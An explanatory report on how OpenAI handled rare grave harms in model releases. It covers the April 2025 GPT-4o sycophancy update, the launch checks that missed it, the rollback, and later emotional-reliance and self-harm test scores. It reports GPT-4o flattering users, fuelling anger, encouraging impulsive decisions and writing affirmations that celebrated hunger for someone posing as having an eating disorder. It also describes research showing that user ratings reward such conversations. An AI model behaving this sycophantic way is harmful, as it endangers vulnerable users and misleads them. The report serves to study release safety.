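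The unknown harm rate matters even more than the choice of measure. If the chatbot worsened only 1 in 2,000 of the suicidal crises, it would harm 600 people a week, and the grave harm would rate as medium on all three grids. OpenAI's prevalence figures fit either assumption.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already faced a release decision about this kind of harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

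The flattery was an annoyance for most users but could have been dangerous for some. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them. The same fault therefore belongs in at least two cells of a matrix, because its severity depends on who is using the chatbot.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The update combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model during training when users clicked "thumbs up". OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

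Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| **Automated tests of ability and behaviour** | Generally good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy |
| **Safety tests** | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| **Trial with a small number of users** | The users seemed to like the new version |
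| **Hands-on use by expert testers** | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI acted on the good numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

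Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's sycophancy clearly went against the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. So OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no launch test to enforce it.

The Claude study gives a reason to distrust the user trial in particular. Users gave a "thumbs up" more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their approval fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them. User ratings are therefore least useful for detecting the most delusional cases, and a model trained on them could learn to cause more such cases.

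A small trial would also have been unlikely to detect a rare, grave harm even if OpenAI had measured the right thing. Suppose an update doubles the share of suicidal users who get a harmful reply, from 1 to 2 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, a company would need about 2,300 such users on each version. Since only 0.15 per cent of weekly users show the signs, a one-week trial would need about 1.5 million people on each version. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but the trial would expose about 23 more suicidal people to a harmful reply.

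OpenAI changed its launch rules in May 2025. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (invented information) as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence comes from imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes brought its handling of such problems closer to its handling of weapons and cyberattacks, although it still doesn't include them in its tracked categories of severe harm.

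### Emotional reliance in later release tests

OpenAI already tested its models for suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, along with the prevalence figures, it announced that its standard safety tests for every new model would also cover *emotional reliance* and other mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis. Emotional reliance means an attachment to the chatbot that damages a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

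OpenAI published the first results with the announcement. It found that in difficult conversations testing for emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. For mental health, the figure rose from 27 to 92 per cent. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave results for the next version, GPT-5.1. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety and abilities. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed OpenAI's safety policies before and after that update and a later one from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

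| Release | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025** | 98.6% → 94.5% | 94.4% → 88.3% | 89.3% → 90.9% (intent) |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026** | 98.9% → 96.1% | 99.1% → 98.1% | 96.7% → 90.1% |

The two rows come from different tests, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Both tests use deliberately difficult conversations, and the second simulates a user who responds to what the model writes.

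OpenAI described the first drop in the score for emotional reliance as slight. The drop was only about four percentage points, but the failure rate almost quadrupled, from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. In August 2026, the failure rate for self-harm tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI released both models, although it acknowledged that the second change was statistically significant.

OpenAI's reason in August was that undesirable replies had not increased in trials with real users. This was better evidence than the 2025 trial, because the company now looked for bad replies in the relevant conversations rather than only asking whether people liked the model. But failing to see an increase is reassuring only if the trial was large enough to reveal one. OpenAI had warned in its GPT-5.1 card that such measurements have wide error bars, because the problem is so rare and the trials are fairly small.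 The company said it would keep monitoring after the August launch and investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

Neither card includes a score that would have stopped the release. OpenAI could set one, such as a rule that an update must not double the failure rate in crisis conversations unless a large enough trial shows no increase. The August update would have broken the first part of that rule, so the debate would have been about whether the trial was large enough.

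More recent results are mostly better. The August card was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of those categories, including emotional reliance and self-harm. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did not differ significantly from their predecessors on the simulated mental-health conversations. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI reported by October that its newer models followed its policies in about 99 per cent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model.

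Outside testers have found improvement too. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI systems and users in crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as requests for stories or role-play about suicide. A test set of mostly obvious emergencies would miss that weakness.

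OpenAI's newest test, MentalHealthBench, covers more of the range. Clinicians wrote the marking criteria for its 1,215 invented conversations and gave each behaviour between −10 and 10 points based on its clinical importance, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Everyday and other non-acute conversations make up 53.5 per cent of the set, and emergencies 28.3 per cent.

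Emergencies are far rarer among real users than in the benchmark, so the average benchmark score is a poor measure of total harm in practice. Giving emergencies extra weight makes sense when the aim is to protect the people in most danger. But the average could still rise if everyday advice improved while emergency replies got worse, so anyone deciding whether to release a model would need to see the emergency score separately.
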